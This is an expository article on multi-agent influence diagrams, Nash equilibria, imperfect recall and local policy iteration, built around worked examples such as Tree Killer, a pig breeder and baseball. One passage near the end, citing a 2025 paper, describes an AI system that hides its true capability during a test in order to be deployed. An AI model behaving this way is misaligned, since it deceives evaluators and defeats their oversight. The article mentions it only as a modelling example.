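# Nash equilibria of limited-information games drawn as graphs, and when local policy iteration finds them

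## Games with limited information and the graphs used to draw them

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several players, such as people, firms or states, make choices and the result for each depends on what the others do. In many games the players know different things when they act. For example, a poker player sees only their own hand, and a bidder at an auction can only guess at the rival bids. Such a game is traditionally drawn as a tree that branches at every move, but the tree gets large fast. A more compact graph has one node for each chance event, decision and payoff, with arrows to show what affects what and who knows what.

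The compact graph also suggests a way to look for an equilibrium, a combination of behaviour in which no player has reason to change their own. The method finds the best rule for one decision while every other rule stays fixed, then moves to the next decision and repeats. In some games this finds an equilibrium in a single pass, and in others it never stops. Telling these games apart takes a little game theory and probability.

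### Payoffs, mixed strategies and Nash equilibrium

In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin without seeing the other's. If the faces match, player 1 wins a penny from player 2; otherwise, player 2 wins a penny from player 1. Each cell in the table below gives player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

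The payoffs are utilities, numbers that measure how much a player wants each outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, a player compares options by their expected utility, which is the sum of each payoff times its probability. A pure strategy chooses one option with certainty, while a mixed strategy gives each option a probability. If player 2 shows heads with probability 3/4, player 1's expected utility is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 from showing heads and −1/2 from showing tails.

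A profile lists one strategy for each player. It is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Matching pennies has no pure Nash equilibrium, because the losing player can always gain by turning the coin over. It is an equilibrium for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability, because every option then earns 0 on average.

A game can also have several equilibria, and they need not be equally good. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gives a two-by-two example in which player 1 chooses a or b and player 2 chooses α or β. The payoffs are (1, 2) for a with α, (2, 1) for b with β, (−1, −4) for a with β and (−4, −1) for b with α. The pairs (a, α) and (b, β) are both equilibria. So is a mixed profile in which player 1 plays a with probability 1/4 and player 2 plays α with probability 3/8, which gives each player an expected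 payoff of −1/4. These probabilities follow from Nash's condition that any pure strategy a player uses with positive probability must be a best response to the other player's strategy. Player 1 will therefore mix only if a and b give the same expected payoff. If q is the probability of α, this means 2q − 1 = 2 − 6q, so q = 3/8.

Nash's central theorem is that "every finite game has an equilibrium point." It covers games with any finite number of players, each with finitely many pure strategies, provided that players may randomize over those strategies. Nash's first proof, in the two-page *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. His 1951 proof uses Brouwer's theorem that a continuous map from a suitable space to itself has at least one fixed point.

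Nash builds such a map on the space of profiles. For each pure strategy, the map takes the player's gain from switching to it, or zero if there is none. It adds that gain to the strategy's current probability, then divides by one plus the player's total gains so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies mixes evenly against an opponent who shows heads three times in four. Heads has a gain of 1/2 and tails has none, so the probability of heads moves from 1/2 to (1/2 + 1/2) / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3. Any profile that the map does not change is an equilibrium. Among the pure strategies a player is using, at least one does no better than the player's current average, so its gain is zero. If any of the player's other strategies had a positive gain, the division would lower this strategy's probability and the profile would change.

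The theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists but does not give a way to find one, because the proof does not show that the map converges when applied repeatedly.

### Hidden moves and forgetful players

The table for matching pennies leaves out timing and information. A game tree puts them in:

```
                  Player 1
          heads  /        \  tails
                /          \
Player 2       x - - - - - - y
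              / \           / \
             h   t         h   t
          1,−1   −1,1   −1,1   1,−1
```

The dashed line joins x and y into an information set, a group of one player's positions that the player cannot tell apart. Player 2 therefore has to act the same way at both. The tree shows player 1 moving first, but it can also represent a game in which both coins are put down at the same time, because in either case player 2 does not know player 1's choice. Without the dashed line, player 2 could choose separately at x and y. This would give player 2 four pure strategies instead of two, and one of them would win every time. A game has imperfect information when at least one information set contains more than one position.

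The same drawing can also represent forgetting, if one player makes both moves and forgets how they placed the first coin before placing the second. Perfect recall rules this out. A player has perfect recall if, at every decision, they still know all their own earlier decisions and everything they had observed when making them.

Memory affects how a player can randomise. A player using a mixed strategy, in Nash's sense, randomly picks one complete plan before play begins, while a player using a behavioural strategy randomises afresh at each information set. Harold Kuhn's 1953 theorem shows that the two are equivalent under perfect recall. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021) prove a version for games described without a tree.

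Mixed and behavioural strategies are not always equivalent without perfect recall, as a small game shows. Ann places two coins and forgets the first before she places the second. Ben, who sees neither, names a face. Ben pays Ann 1 if her coins match and he named the other face, and otherwise no money changes hands. If Ann could draw a whole plan in advance, choosing two heads or two tails with equal chances, she would win half the time whatever Ben did. If she has to randomise separately at each coin, the most she can guarantee is an average of 1/4, by tossing both fairly. But whatever probabilities Ben uses, she can average at least 1/2 by setting both coins to the face he names less often. An equilibrium in behavioural strategies would therefore have to give Ann at least 1/2, or she would switch, and at most 1/4, or Ben would switch, so none exists. Nash's theorem still holds because it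 allows a single draw over complete plans. But the graphs used in this subject attach a separate rule to each decision, and the theorem does not guarantee an equilibrium in such rules when players forget.

### Bayesian networks and d-separation

A Bayesian network represents probabilities using a directed graph without cycles, in which each node is an uncertain quantity. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. The product of all the tables is the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every complete combination of values.

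*Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (Lauritzen and Nilsson, 2001) gives the example of a pig breeder worried about a disease. A vet tests each pig once a month, and the test is imperfect. Three nodes can represent a pig's health in month 1, its test result that month, and its health in month 2 if nobody treats it. Arrows run from health in month 1 to each of the other two nodes.

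| Health in month 1 | Probability | Positive test | Ill in month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Healthy | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The chance that the pig is ill, tests positive and is still ill a month later is 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.072. A table of all eight combinations would need seven separate numbers, while the network needs only five. The difference is small here but grows quickly with the number of nodes.

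The graph also shows which facts are relevant to which others. Before any test, the chance that the pig is ill in month 2 is 0.27. After a positive test, it is about 0.53. But if the breeder knew for certain that the pig was ill in month 1, the chance would be 0.90 whatever the test had shown. The test helps predict the pig's health in month 2 only because it gives evidence about its health in month 1, so it adds nothing once the breeder knows the pig's health in month 1.

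Observing a node where two arrows meet has the opposite effect. Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* describes a contest in which two coin spins determine a prize. Suppose the contestant wins if the coins match. The spins are independent, so seeing one coin reveals nothing about the other. Once we know that the contestant has won, seeing either coin reveals the other.

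Judea Pearl's d-separation criterion turns these observations into a general test. A path is any sequence of arrows linking two nodes, whichever way the arrows point. Let S be the set of nodes with observed values.

- A node on the path where the arrows do not meet head to head blocks the path if it is in S.
- A node on the path where two arrows do meet head to head blocks the path unless that node, or one of its descendants, is in S.

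One blocking node closes a path, and S d-separates two nodes if every path between them is closed. An example from Shachter uses both rules. A visitor to a friend's house starts to sneeze and fears a cold, then notices scratches on the furniture. Scratches suggest a cat, a cat could set off an allergy, and allergies and colds both cause sneezing. Before the sneeze, the scratches have no bearing on whether the visitor has a cold, because two arrows on the path between them meet at "sneezing". Observing the sneeze opens the path, and the scratches now make a cold less likely. If the visitor then sees the cat, the path closes again, because the scratches mattered only as a sign of a cat.

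If S d-separates two nodes, they are independent given S, whatever numbers are in the tables. An open path means only that they may be dependent. In the coin contest, for example, an arrow runs from each spin to the prize, but if the coins are fair, seeing one coin leaves the chance of winning at exactly one half. Any test for dependence that uses only the graph has the same limitation, including the test for whether one decision depends on another.

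### From one decision maker to several

Influence diagrams add decisions and payoffs to a Bayesian network. In *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, Howard and Matheson (2005) date the invention to the mid-1970s and present it as a replacement for clumsy work with decision trees, the one-player counterparts of game trees. Their original paper, republished in a journal as *Influence Diagrams* (2005), aims for a description that a computer can process and people without technical training can read. An arrow into a decision, called an information arc, means that the decision maker knows the value at the arrow's tail when deciding.

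The early diagrams assumed "no forgetting", which means that whatever the decision maker knows or does at one decision stays known at all later ones. This is perfect recall for a single player. Zhang, Qi and Poole (1993) explain in *A Computational Theory of Decision Networks* that Howard and Matheson needed the assumption to convert a diagram into a decision tree, which was how they solved it.

Zhang and his co-authors dropped it, together with the rules that all decisions follow one fixed order and that the diagram has a single payoff node. They wanted to allow more than one decision maker and to leave out information that makes no difference. In their main example, an oil prospector orders a seismic test, drills, and later sets a sales policy. Once the prospector knows how much oil came up and how good it is, the old test result has no bearing on how to sell it, so the diagram has no arrow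 from the test result to the sales policy. A missing arrow can therefore mean either that the prospector never saw the result or that the prospector saw it but has no use for it.

Lauritzen and Nilsson studied decision makers who forget. Their limited memory influence diagram, or LIMID, has one overall payoff, and each decision can use only the information shown by its own incoming arrows. Their pig example compares a breeder who keeps full records with one who keeps none and sees only the current month's test. A rule has to cover every context, meaning every combination of observed values. At the third visit the record-keeper has three test results and two past treatments to consider, which makes 32 contexts, while the breeder without records has two. By a twelfth visit the record-keeper would have more than eight million, and the other breeder would still have two. Yet the best plan without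 records is worth almost as much in this example, at 727 Danish kroner per pig compared with 729 for the best plan with them. The example is invented, and forgetting would reduce the payoff much more if only a run of tests could reveal the disease.

*The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams* (2012) notes that each group also found conditions under which a diagram can violate the no-forgetting assumption without becoming hard to solve. Under these conditions, dynamic programming still gives an exact solution by working backwards through the decisions.

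In all of this work there was a single payoff to maximise, and several decision makers could appear only as a team. In *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, Koller and Milch (2001) assigned each decision and payoff node to a player, so that players could have different goals. By their account, this possibility had been raised in print in 1986 but then not pursued. Their construction works because a policy, the rule for a decision, gives a probability to each option in each context, as a conditional table does in a Bayesian network. Once every decision has a policy, the game becomes a Bayesian network, from which each player's expected payoff can be calculated. They left open how the diagrams relate to finer notions of equilibrium. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) took up that question in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*.

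When players have separate payoffs, improving one policy at a time can go on for ever or stop at a profile that is not an equilibrium. With a single payoff, no improvement can undo an earlier one, because each raises the same number. But in matching pennies, if the players take turns and always switch to a pure best reply, they keep turning their coins over for ever. In the game between Ann and Ben, if both randomise evenly throughout, Ann wins a quarter of the time and neither player can gain by changing a single policy. This is not an equilibrium, because Ann would double her winnings by changing both of her policies together. When does improving one policy at a time reach a Nash equilibrium?

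## Drawing a game as a graph

Local policy iteration uses only the graph's arrows and tables, so any mistake in them carries through to the answer. Five steps turn a description of a game into a multi-agent influence diagram.

1. List the chance events, the decisions and the payoff terms, and draw one node for each. A player who cares about several things can have several payoff nodes, whose values add up.
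2. Assign each decision and each payoff node to a player. Chance events belong to nobody.
3. Draw an arrow into each chance event and each payoff node from everything that directly affects it.
4. Draw an information arc into each decision from everything the player knows when making it. This includes any earlier decisions and observations that the player still remembers.
5. Fill in the tables. A chance node needs a probability for each of its values, given every combination of its parents' values. A payoff node needs one number for every such combination. Decisions stay blank, because the players choose those tables themselves.

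The arrows must not form a loop. If they do, something in the drawing depends on itself, as when a player observes the result of a decision before making it.

Deciding what to list takes some judgement. In *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025) model a deterrer who threatens to retaliate if attacked. The threat comes first, but they do not treat it as a decision. The payoffs depend on whether the deterrer is committed to carrying out the threat or is bluffing, and on whether the adversary attacks. If the adversary attacks a committed deterrer, each side loses 1,000. If it attacks a bluffer, the deterrer loses 1 and the adversary gains 1. If there is no attack, a committed deterrer gains 1 and the adversary loses 1, while a bluff leaves both at 0.

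If the adversary cannot tell a commitment from a bluff, the graph has no information arc between the two players' decisions. The game then has two pure equilibria: the deterrer commits and the adversary does not attack, or the deterrer bluffs and the adversary attacks. Adding an information arc from the deterrer's decision to the adversary's lets the adversary attack bluffers and leave committed deterrers alone. The deterrer's best response to that policy is to commit.

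### The Tree Killer game

Koller and Milch introduce their diagrams with a story about two neighbours. Alice is considering building a patio, which would be worth more to her if a tree in Bob's yard didn't block the view of the ocean. She could poison the tree, which might make it sick. Bob can see whether the tree is sick but not whether anyone has poisoned it. He can pay for a tree doctor, who makes it less likely that the tree will die over the winter. Alice must decide about the patio before then. She knows whether a doctor came, but she cannot see how healthy the tree is.

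In the drawing below, decisions are in square brackets, chance events in round brackets and payoffs in curly brackets. The letters A and B mark what belongs to Alice and to Bob, and broken lines are information arcs. The story does not include a penalty for poisoning, but Alice would have little reason to hold back without one, so the drawing adds one called "Effort".

```
{Effort A} <-- [Poison A] - - - - - - - - - - - -> [Patio A] --> {View A}
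                    |           {Cost B}               ^            ^
                    |               ^                  :            |
                    v               |                  :            |
                 (Sick) - - -> [Doctor B] - - - - - - -+            |
                    |               |                               |
                    |               v                               |
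                    +----------> (Dead) ----------------------------+
                                    |
                                    v
                                {Tree B}
```

Poisoning affects whether the tree gets sick. Sickness and the doctor's treatment both affect whether it dies. Bob pays for the doctor and wants to keep his tree, so he has a payoff node for each. Alice's view payoff depends on whether she builds the patio and whether the tree is dead. The information arcs into the patio decision mean Alice knows whether a doctor came and remembers whether she poisoned the tree. The arc into Bob's decision means he can see whether the tree is sick.

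The missing arrows are assumptions too, and they are easier to overlook:

- Poison to Doctor: Bob does not see the poisoning, so he can only guess at it from the state of the tree.
- Sick to Patio: Alice does not see the tree's health. She has to infer it from what she did and from whether Bob called a doctor.
- Dead to Patio: Alice builds before the winter, so she cannot wait to see what happens to the tree.
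- Poison to Dead: poison can kill the tree only by making it sick. Once we know whether the tree is sick, the poisoning tells us nothing more about whether it will die.
- Patio to either of Bob's payoffs: Bob does not care whether Alice has a patio.
- Poison to either of Bob's payoffs: Bob minds losing the tree, but a poisoned tree is no worse for him than one that dies naturally.

Private information needs no special notation. *Reasoning about causality in games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a job market in which workers know whether they are hard-working or lazy, but the firm sees only whether they went to university. The worker's temperament is a chance node with an information arc to the worker's decision about university but none to the firm's hiring decision. Temperament also has an arrow to the firm's payoff, because that payoff depends on it.

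### The formal definition and expected utility

A multi-agent influence diagram has a finite set of players and a directed graph without cycles. Its nodes are chance nodes, decision nodes and utility (payoff) nodes. Each decision and utility node belongs to exactly one player. Chance and decision nodes have finitely many possible values. Each chance node X has a table of probabilities Pr(x | pa), where pa is a combination of values of X's parents. Each utility node U has no outgoing arrows and has a function U(pa) that gives a single number for each combination of its parents' values.

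In 2021 Hammond and colleagues distinguished the diagram, which is the graph alone, from the model, which is the graph with its tables. This is useful because the graph alone is enough to determine some properties, such as which nodes must be independent.

Write π(d | pa) for the probability that the policy for decision D gives to option d in context pa. In the Bayesian network that a full profile produces, the probability of a complete combination of values is the product of all the relevant entries. For Tree Killer it is

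π(poison) × Pr(sick | poison) × π(doctor | sick) × Pr(dead | sick, doctor) × π(patio | poison, doctor).

Player i's expected utility under profile π is

EUᵢ(π) = Σ over i's utility nodes U, Σ over combinations pa of U's parents: U(pa) × Pr^π(pa),

where Pr^π is the distribution that the completed network defines. Alice's expected utility, for example, has an effort term and a view term. The view term takes her payoff for each combination of patio and tree, multiplies it by the probability of that combination, and adds up the results.

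*Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2008) gives a baseball example with numbers for the formula. The batting manager decides whether a runner should try to steal a base. At the same time, the pitching manager decides whether to order a pitch-out, a deliberately wide throw that makes it easier to get the runner out. Both know which team is ahead. The table gives the batting manager's payoffs when the batting team leads.

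| Decisions | Chance that the runner is out | Payoff if out | Payoff if safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal, pitch-out | 0.8 | −60 | 110 |
| Steal, no pitch-out | 0.6 | −80 | 110 |
| No steal, pitch-out | 0 | – | 10 |
| No steal, no pitch-out | 0 | – | 0 |

Suppose the batting manager orders a steal with probability 0.75 and the pitching manager orders a pitch-out with probability 0.9. A steal has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−60) + 0.2 × 110 = −26 against a pitch-out, and −4 otherwise. The batting manager's expected utility is therefore 0.75 × (0.9 × (−26) + 0.1 × (−4)) + 0.25 × (0.9 × 10) = −15.6. He would get 9 by never stealing, so this profile is not an equilibrium.

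### Turning the graph into a game tree

Koller and Milch show how to convert any such diagram into a game tree. The game tree needs to branch only on the decisions and on whatever players observe when making them. In Tree Killer, these are the poisoning, the sickness, the doctor and the patio. The game tree doesn't need a branch for whether the real tree dies, because nobody sees that before acting.

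We then order these nodes so that no arrow points backwards, and branch on each in turn. With two values at every node, the game tree for Tree Killer has 16 leaves. Two positions for the same decision go into one information set if they agree on the values of that decision's parents. Bob has four positions in two information sets, one for a sick tree and one for a healthy tree. Alice has eight positions when she decides about the patio. They form four information sets, because she knows whether she poisoned the tree and whether a doctor came, but not whether the tree is sick.

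The graph's tables then supply the probabilities and payoffs. Some probabilities may need to be calculated when the game tree leaves out a hidden cause. The pig breeder, for example, sees a test result but not the disease, so the game tree branches on the test. The chance of a positive result in the first month is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.17. The payoff at each leaf is an average over whatever the game tree leaves out, which in Tree Killer is whether the tree survives the winter.

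None of these numbers depends on the players' policies, because every earlier decision has a known value at that point in the tree, and a later decision cannot affect the chance event.

The conversion preserves expected payoffs because each context in the graph matches one information set in the tree. A policy therefore gives instructions for information sets, as a behavioural strategy does. When the instructions match, play reaches each leaf with the probability that the Bayesian network gives to that leaf's combination of values. The leaf's payoff is the expected payoff given those values, so averaging over the leaves gives the same expected utility as the graph. So if no player can gain by switching policies in the graph, no player can gain by switching behavioural strategies in the tree. The match does not extend to plans drawn at random before play, such as Ann's in the coin game with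 Ben.

Hammond and colleagues also show how to convert trees to graphs, which requires some knowledge of what the tree represents. In one example, two taxis choose in turn between waiting outside a cheap hotel and an expensive one. The tree has two positions for the second taxi, one for each choice by the first. A literal translation would make these two separate decision nodes, but a single node with an information arc from the first taxi's choice is simpler.

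Positions can share a node in this way if they offer the same number of options, they give the player the same kinds of information, and no two lie on the same path through the tree. Even then, the modeller has to judge whether they are the same decision. Merging can also create contexts that play never reaches. A policy's choices there don't affect anyone's payoff, so several profiles in the graph may correspond to one in the tree, and the Nash equilibria still match. An absent-minded player, who can pass through the same information set twice in one play, needs extra nodes.

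### When the graph is smaller and when it is larger

A node with k two-valued parents has a table with 2ᵏ rows, while a game tree doubles in size with every two-valued decision or observed event. Tree Killer is too small for this to matter much. Its tree lists 32 payoffs, two at each leaf, while the four payoff nodes in its graph need ten entries in all. But a game with 30 two-valued decisions and observed events has a tree with more than a billion leaves. If none of these nodes has more than three parents, their tables in the graph have at most 240 rows in total. The payoff tables also stay small if each payoff term depends on only a few variables. In Koller and Milch's Road game, about landowners building along a new road, the graph grows in proportion to the number of owners, while the tree grows exponentially.

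Perfect recall reduces this saving, because each later decision has arcs from all the player's earlier decisions and observations. The graph is still small, but a policy needs an entry for every possible history, as it did for the pig breeder who kept records.

The graph can also be larger than the tree in asymmetric games, where earlier moves determine which later decisions arise. Suppose two players take turns for up to twenty turns, and either can end the game on their turn. The tree has 21 leaves, one for each turn on which the game could end and one for reaching the limit. A naive graph would give each player a single payoff node with arrows from all twenty decisions. Each node's table would have 2²⁰ rows, more than a million, nearly all of which would include moves made after the game was over.

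One remedy is to store each table as a small tree. In the stopping game, we would read down the payoff table only until we found the turn on which somebody stopped, so 21 entries would be enough. Hammond and colleagues note that with tables stored this way, a graph never needs more space than the game tree. Another remedy is to redraw the game with a chance node after each turn that records whether the game is still running. This node needs only the previous turn's chance node and the latest decision as parents. Each turn can then have its own small payoff node.

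### Common mistakes and how to spot them

A LIMID does not include memory arcs by default, and they are easy to forget. A player has perfect recall if each of their decisions, along with all its parents, is a parent of every later decision they make.

In Tree Killer, leaving out the arc from Poison to Patio cuts the number of contexts for the patio decision from four to two, but it can also keep Alice from reaching a better outcome. Suppose Bob never calls a doctor, and the tree dies if and only if Alice poisons it. Poisoning lowers her payoff by 1, a patio with a view adds 4, and a patio without one subtracts 2. If her current policies are to do neither, she gets 0. Switching only to poisoning gives her −1, and switching only to building gives her −2, so improving one policy at a time stops there, even though doing both would give her 3. With the memory arc, her patio policy has a separate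 entry for having poisoned the tree. The best choice in that entry is to build, and once her policy includes that choice, switching to poisoning raises her payoff.

Another mistake is to draw an observation as a cause. Suppose Bob judges the tree's health by its leaves. Sickness affects the leaves, so the arrow should run from Sick to Leaves, with an information arc from Leaves to Doctor. A modeller thinking of Bob's reasoning might instead draw an arrow from Leaves to Sick. Poison and Leaves would then be independent causes of sickness, so Alice could poison the tree without making Bob any more likely to call a doctor. A quick check is to change Alice's policy from never poisoning to always poisoning and see whether the probability of a doctor's visit changes.

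Hammond and colleagues point out in the job-market paper that arrows between chance nodes do not always have to follow cause and effect. The graph only has to give the right probabilities under every profile. For the pig breeder's first visit, we could draw an arrow from the test result to the disease if we recalculated the tables. The chance of illness after a positive test would be 0.08 / 0.17, or about 0.47. This works because the breeder has made no decision before the first test. In Tree Killer, an arrow from Leaves to Sick would give the right probabilities only if we also added an arrow from Poison to Leaves.

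It is also a mistake to treat an information arc as a cause. If a modeller assumes that Bob calls a doctor nine times out of ten when the tree is sick, and enters that figure in a table, Bob's decision becomes a chance event. In the model, he would then call at the same rate however much the doctor charged.

Finally, the numbers can be wrong. For the baseball game, Gal and Pfeffer report an equilibrium in which the batting manager, when ahead, orders a steal with probability 0.2. In their tables, a steal is worth −26 against a pitch-out and −4 otherwise, while staying put is worth 10 against a pitch-out and 0 otherwise. Comparing the options in this single context is enough to show that stealing is worse in both cases, so either the tables or the reported solution must contain an error.

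### Similar graphs with different meanings

*Graphical Models for Game Theory* (Kearns, Littman and Singh, 2001) describes graphical games, in which each node is a player. A line without an arrowhead joins two players if the action of one can directly affect the payoff of the other. Each player acts once, and the graph has no chance nodes or information arcs. Each payoff table is smaller because it covers only a player and their neighbours. For example, if 20 salespeople each have two options and compete only with the two nearest others, each table has eight entries instead of more than a million. In an influence diagram of the same game, each player has one decision node with no parents, and one payoff node with arrows from that decision and the neighbours' decisions.

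Ordinary influence diagrams assume that all the players have the same game in mind. Gal and Pfeffer developed networks of influence diagrams, which allow for conflicting beliefs. Each node, called a block, is a complete multi-agent influence diagram that represents one view of the game. Special chance nodes inside a block give the probabilities with which one player thinks another is using each view. In one version of the baseball game, the pitching manager believes that the runner is slow but thinks there is an 80% chance that the batting manager believes the runner is fast. The network has two blocks, which differ in the table for the runner's speed. The pitching manager therefore expects a steal, but does not order a pitch-out, because a slow runner will probably be out anyway. The batting manager, who knows that the runner is slow, does not order a steal. Any such network can be converted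 into a single influence diagram, even if the blocks refer to each other in a circle, but the result is usually large and hard to read.

In *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) go further by dropping the common prior, a shared starting distribution from which all the players' beliefs derive. They describe networks of influence diagrams as relying on a common prior, although Gal and Pfeffer say that their blocks can relax this assumption. In Foxabbott et al.'s example, a human tests whether an AI system is honest about its capabilities, but the system believes that the test is for dangerous capabilities. The system therefore hides its high capability in order to be deployed. The human can see the true level and refuses to deploy a dishonest system. Each acts sensibly given their own view of the game, but their combined behaviour is not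 a Nash equilibrium in either view.

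## Choosing what counts as an equilibrium

Local policy iteration stops at a policy profile where no player can raise their payoff by changing the policy at just one of their decisions. A Nash equilibrium also requires that no player can raise their payoff by changing several of their policies together.

To state both tests, write πᵢ for player i's strategy and π₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone else. A profile π is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy σᵢ,

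EUᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ EUᵢ(σᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

A strategy profile π is stable decision by decision if the inequality holds for every σᵢ that differs from πᵢ at just one decision. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore stable decision by decision. The converse holds if each player has only one decision, because the policy for that decision is then the player's whole strategy.

### One player, two choices and no memory

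Suppose one player chooses 0 or 1, forgets the choice, and then chooses 0 or 1 again. The payoffs are as follows.

| | Second choice: 0 | Second choice: 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **First choice: 0** | 1 | 0 |
| **First choice: 1** | 0 | 2 |

Choosing 0 both times gives a payoff of 1, and changing either choice alone would lower it to 0. The profile is therefore stable when each decision is considered separately, even though choosing 1 both times gives 2. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same payoffs and points out that the gap has no upper limit. Choosing 0 both times would still be stable if choosing 1 both times gave a million.

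A third profile is stable. If the player chooses 1 with probability p the first time and q the second time, the expected utility is 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). When q = 1/3, choosing 0 or 1 the first time gives the same expected utility, 2/3, so the player cannot gain by changing p. By symmetry, the player cannot gain by changing q when p = 1/3. The profile with p = q = 1/3 is therefore stable, although it gives a lower expected utility than choosing 0 both times.

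The appropriate test depends on who is choosing. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) describes the multiselves approach, which treats a forgetful player as a team whose members act independently, one at each information set. Each member takes the others' behaviour as given, so two 0s count as an equilibrium. But a player who plans before the game starts can decide to choose 1 both times, and then needs to remember only the plan.

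Another reading is that the forgetful player is an organisation whose agents share the same interests, act at different times and follow instructions. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, trace this reading to a 1957 paper by Isbell. Whoever writes the instructions can change several at once, so the Nash test is the right one.

The tests can give different results even when the player remembers the first choice. Suppose the second policy has a separate entry for each first choice, and the player currently plans to choose 0 first and then 0 again whatever the first choice was. Changing only the first policy leads to a 1 followed by a 0, which gives a payoff of 0. Changing only the second policy does not help either, because play never reaches the context in which the first choice was 1. The plan is therefore stable, even though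 its payoff is only 1.

The test allows the bad entry because it measures gains from the start of the game. If the player's first choice were 1 with probability 0.01, correcting the entry would raise the expected payoff by 2 for a player already in that context, but by only 0.02 from the start of the game. At probability zero, the gain from the start is zero. One remedy is to choose the best option in every context, including those that the current profile never reaches. That is easy in this game because the context determines each option's payoff. In other games, the player would need some belief about how they had arrived in a context that the profile never reaches, and Tewolde and colleagues note that there are many ways to choose that belief.

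### Three ways to randomise

A player can randomise separately at each decision (a behavioural strategy) or once, over complete plans (a mixed strategy). In a correlated equilibrium, the players act on a shared random signal instead.

In *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) show how to represent a mixed strategy in the graph. They add a decision node with no parents, whose values are the player's possible plans, and information arcs from it to all of that player's other decisions. The player chooses a probability for each plan, one plan is sampled, and each later decision follows that plan.

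The extra arcs show that a player who has forgotten their first move must still know which plan they randomly drew, perhaps from a written note. Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026) object in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* that mixed strategies therefore assume memory that players in such games are supposed to lack, and they use behavioural strategies instead.

Mixed strategies can also take far more space to write down than behavioural strategies. The pig breeder without records has two contexts at each of three visits, so a behavioural strategy needs six probabilities. There are 2⁶ = 64 complete plans, so a mixed strategy needs 63. The breeder who keeps records has 2 + 8 + 32 = 42 contexts, so a behavioural strategy needs 42 probabilities and a mixed strategy needs more than four trillion.

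Drawing a plan in advance can make other players' decisions depend on each other in new ways. In one game that Hammond and colleagues describe, a player makes two choices, and another player has to guess the second choice after seeing a report of the first. A third player decides whether the report is accurate or reversed. If the two choices are random and independent, the report doesn't help the guesser. But if the first player draws a plan that always makes the two choices the same, the report reveals the second choice, as long as the guesser knows whether it is reversed. The guesser's best policy then depends on the third player's policy, although the original arrows don't show this dependence.

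In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a complete plan for each player from a joint distribution that all the players know, and recommends each plan to its player. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from their recommendation, given what they have learned from it. In Nash's two-by-two example, the players could toss a coin in public to choose between the two pure equilibria, with payoffs (1, 2) and (2, 1). Each would get 1.5 on average, and neither would gain by departing from the equilibrium chosen.

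Public signals can only average over a game's Nash equilibria, but private signals can do better, as a version of the game of chicken shows. Two cyclists meet at a narrow bridge. If both give way, each gets 6. If only one gives way, that cyclist gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither does, both get 0. A mediator chooses with equal probability among the three combinations in which at least one cyclist gives way, and tells each cyclist only their own action.

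A cyclist who hears "give way" knows that the other is equally likely to have heard either instruction. Giving way then has an expected payoff of (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and going ahead has one of (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. A cyclist who hears "go" knows that the other will give way, and gets 7 by going ahead but only 6 by giving way. Both therefore obey, and each averages 5. Their combined payoff is 10, while the highest combined payoff in any Nash equilibrium of this game is about 9.33.

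### When an equilibrium is certain to exist

Whether an equilibrium in separate policies exists can depend on how the decisions rely on each other. Decision A relies on decision B if the best policy at A can depend on the policy used at B. The relevance graph has one node for each decision and an arrow from A to B whenever A relies on B. We can find these arrows using d-separation, without solving the game.

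A game has sufficient information if its relevance graph has no cycles. It has sufficient recall if, for each player, the part of the relevance graph that contains only that player's own decisions has no cycles. Fox and colleagues bring together three existence results:

| Condition | Nash equilibrium that must exist |
|---|---|
| Sufficient information | In pure policies |
| Sufficient recall | In behavioural policies |
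| None | In mixed strategies |

The result for mixed strategies is Nash's theorem. For sufficient recall, Fox and colleagues rely on a proof by Hammond and colleagues, who say the result is implicit in Koller and Milch's work. The proof for sufficient information is adapted from the one by Hammond and colleagues.

A game can have sufficient information even if its players do not see everything. In an example from Fox and colleagues, a driverless taxi decides whether to offer Alice a discount, and Alice decides whether to accept the ride. The taxi's operator pays a penalty if she refuses and the taxi has not yet made its quota of journeys. Alice cannot see the journey count, but her payoff depends only on the price and her own choice, so her best policy is the same whatever pricing policy the taxi follows. The taxi's best policy does depend on hers. This gives one arrow between the two decisions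 and no cycle, so a pure equilibrium must exist.

In matching pennies, each player's best policy depends on the other's, so the two arrows between their policies form a cycle. The game therefore lacks sufficient information, and it has no pure equilibrium. It does have sufficient recall, because each player makes only one decision and so can't have a cycle among their own decisions. In its behavioural equilibrium, each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability.

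Perfect recall implies sufficient recall, but a player with sufficient recall can still forget things. Suppose a player sees a coin, chooses left or right, forgets the coin but remembers the choice, and then chooses up or down. If the payoff depends only on the two choices, the coin does not affect whether up or down is better. The second decision does not rely on the first, so there is no cycle.

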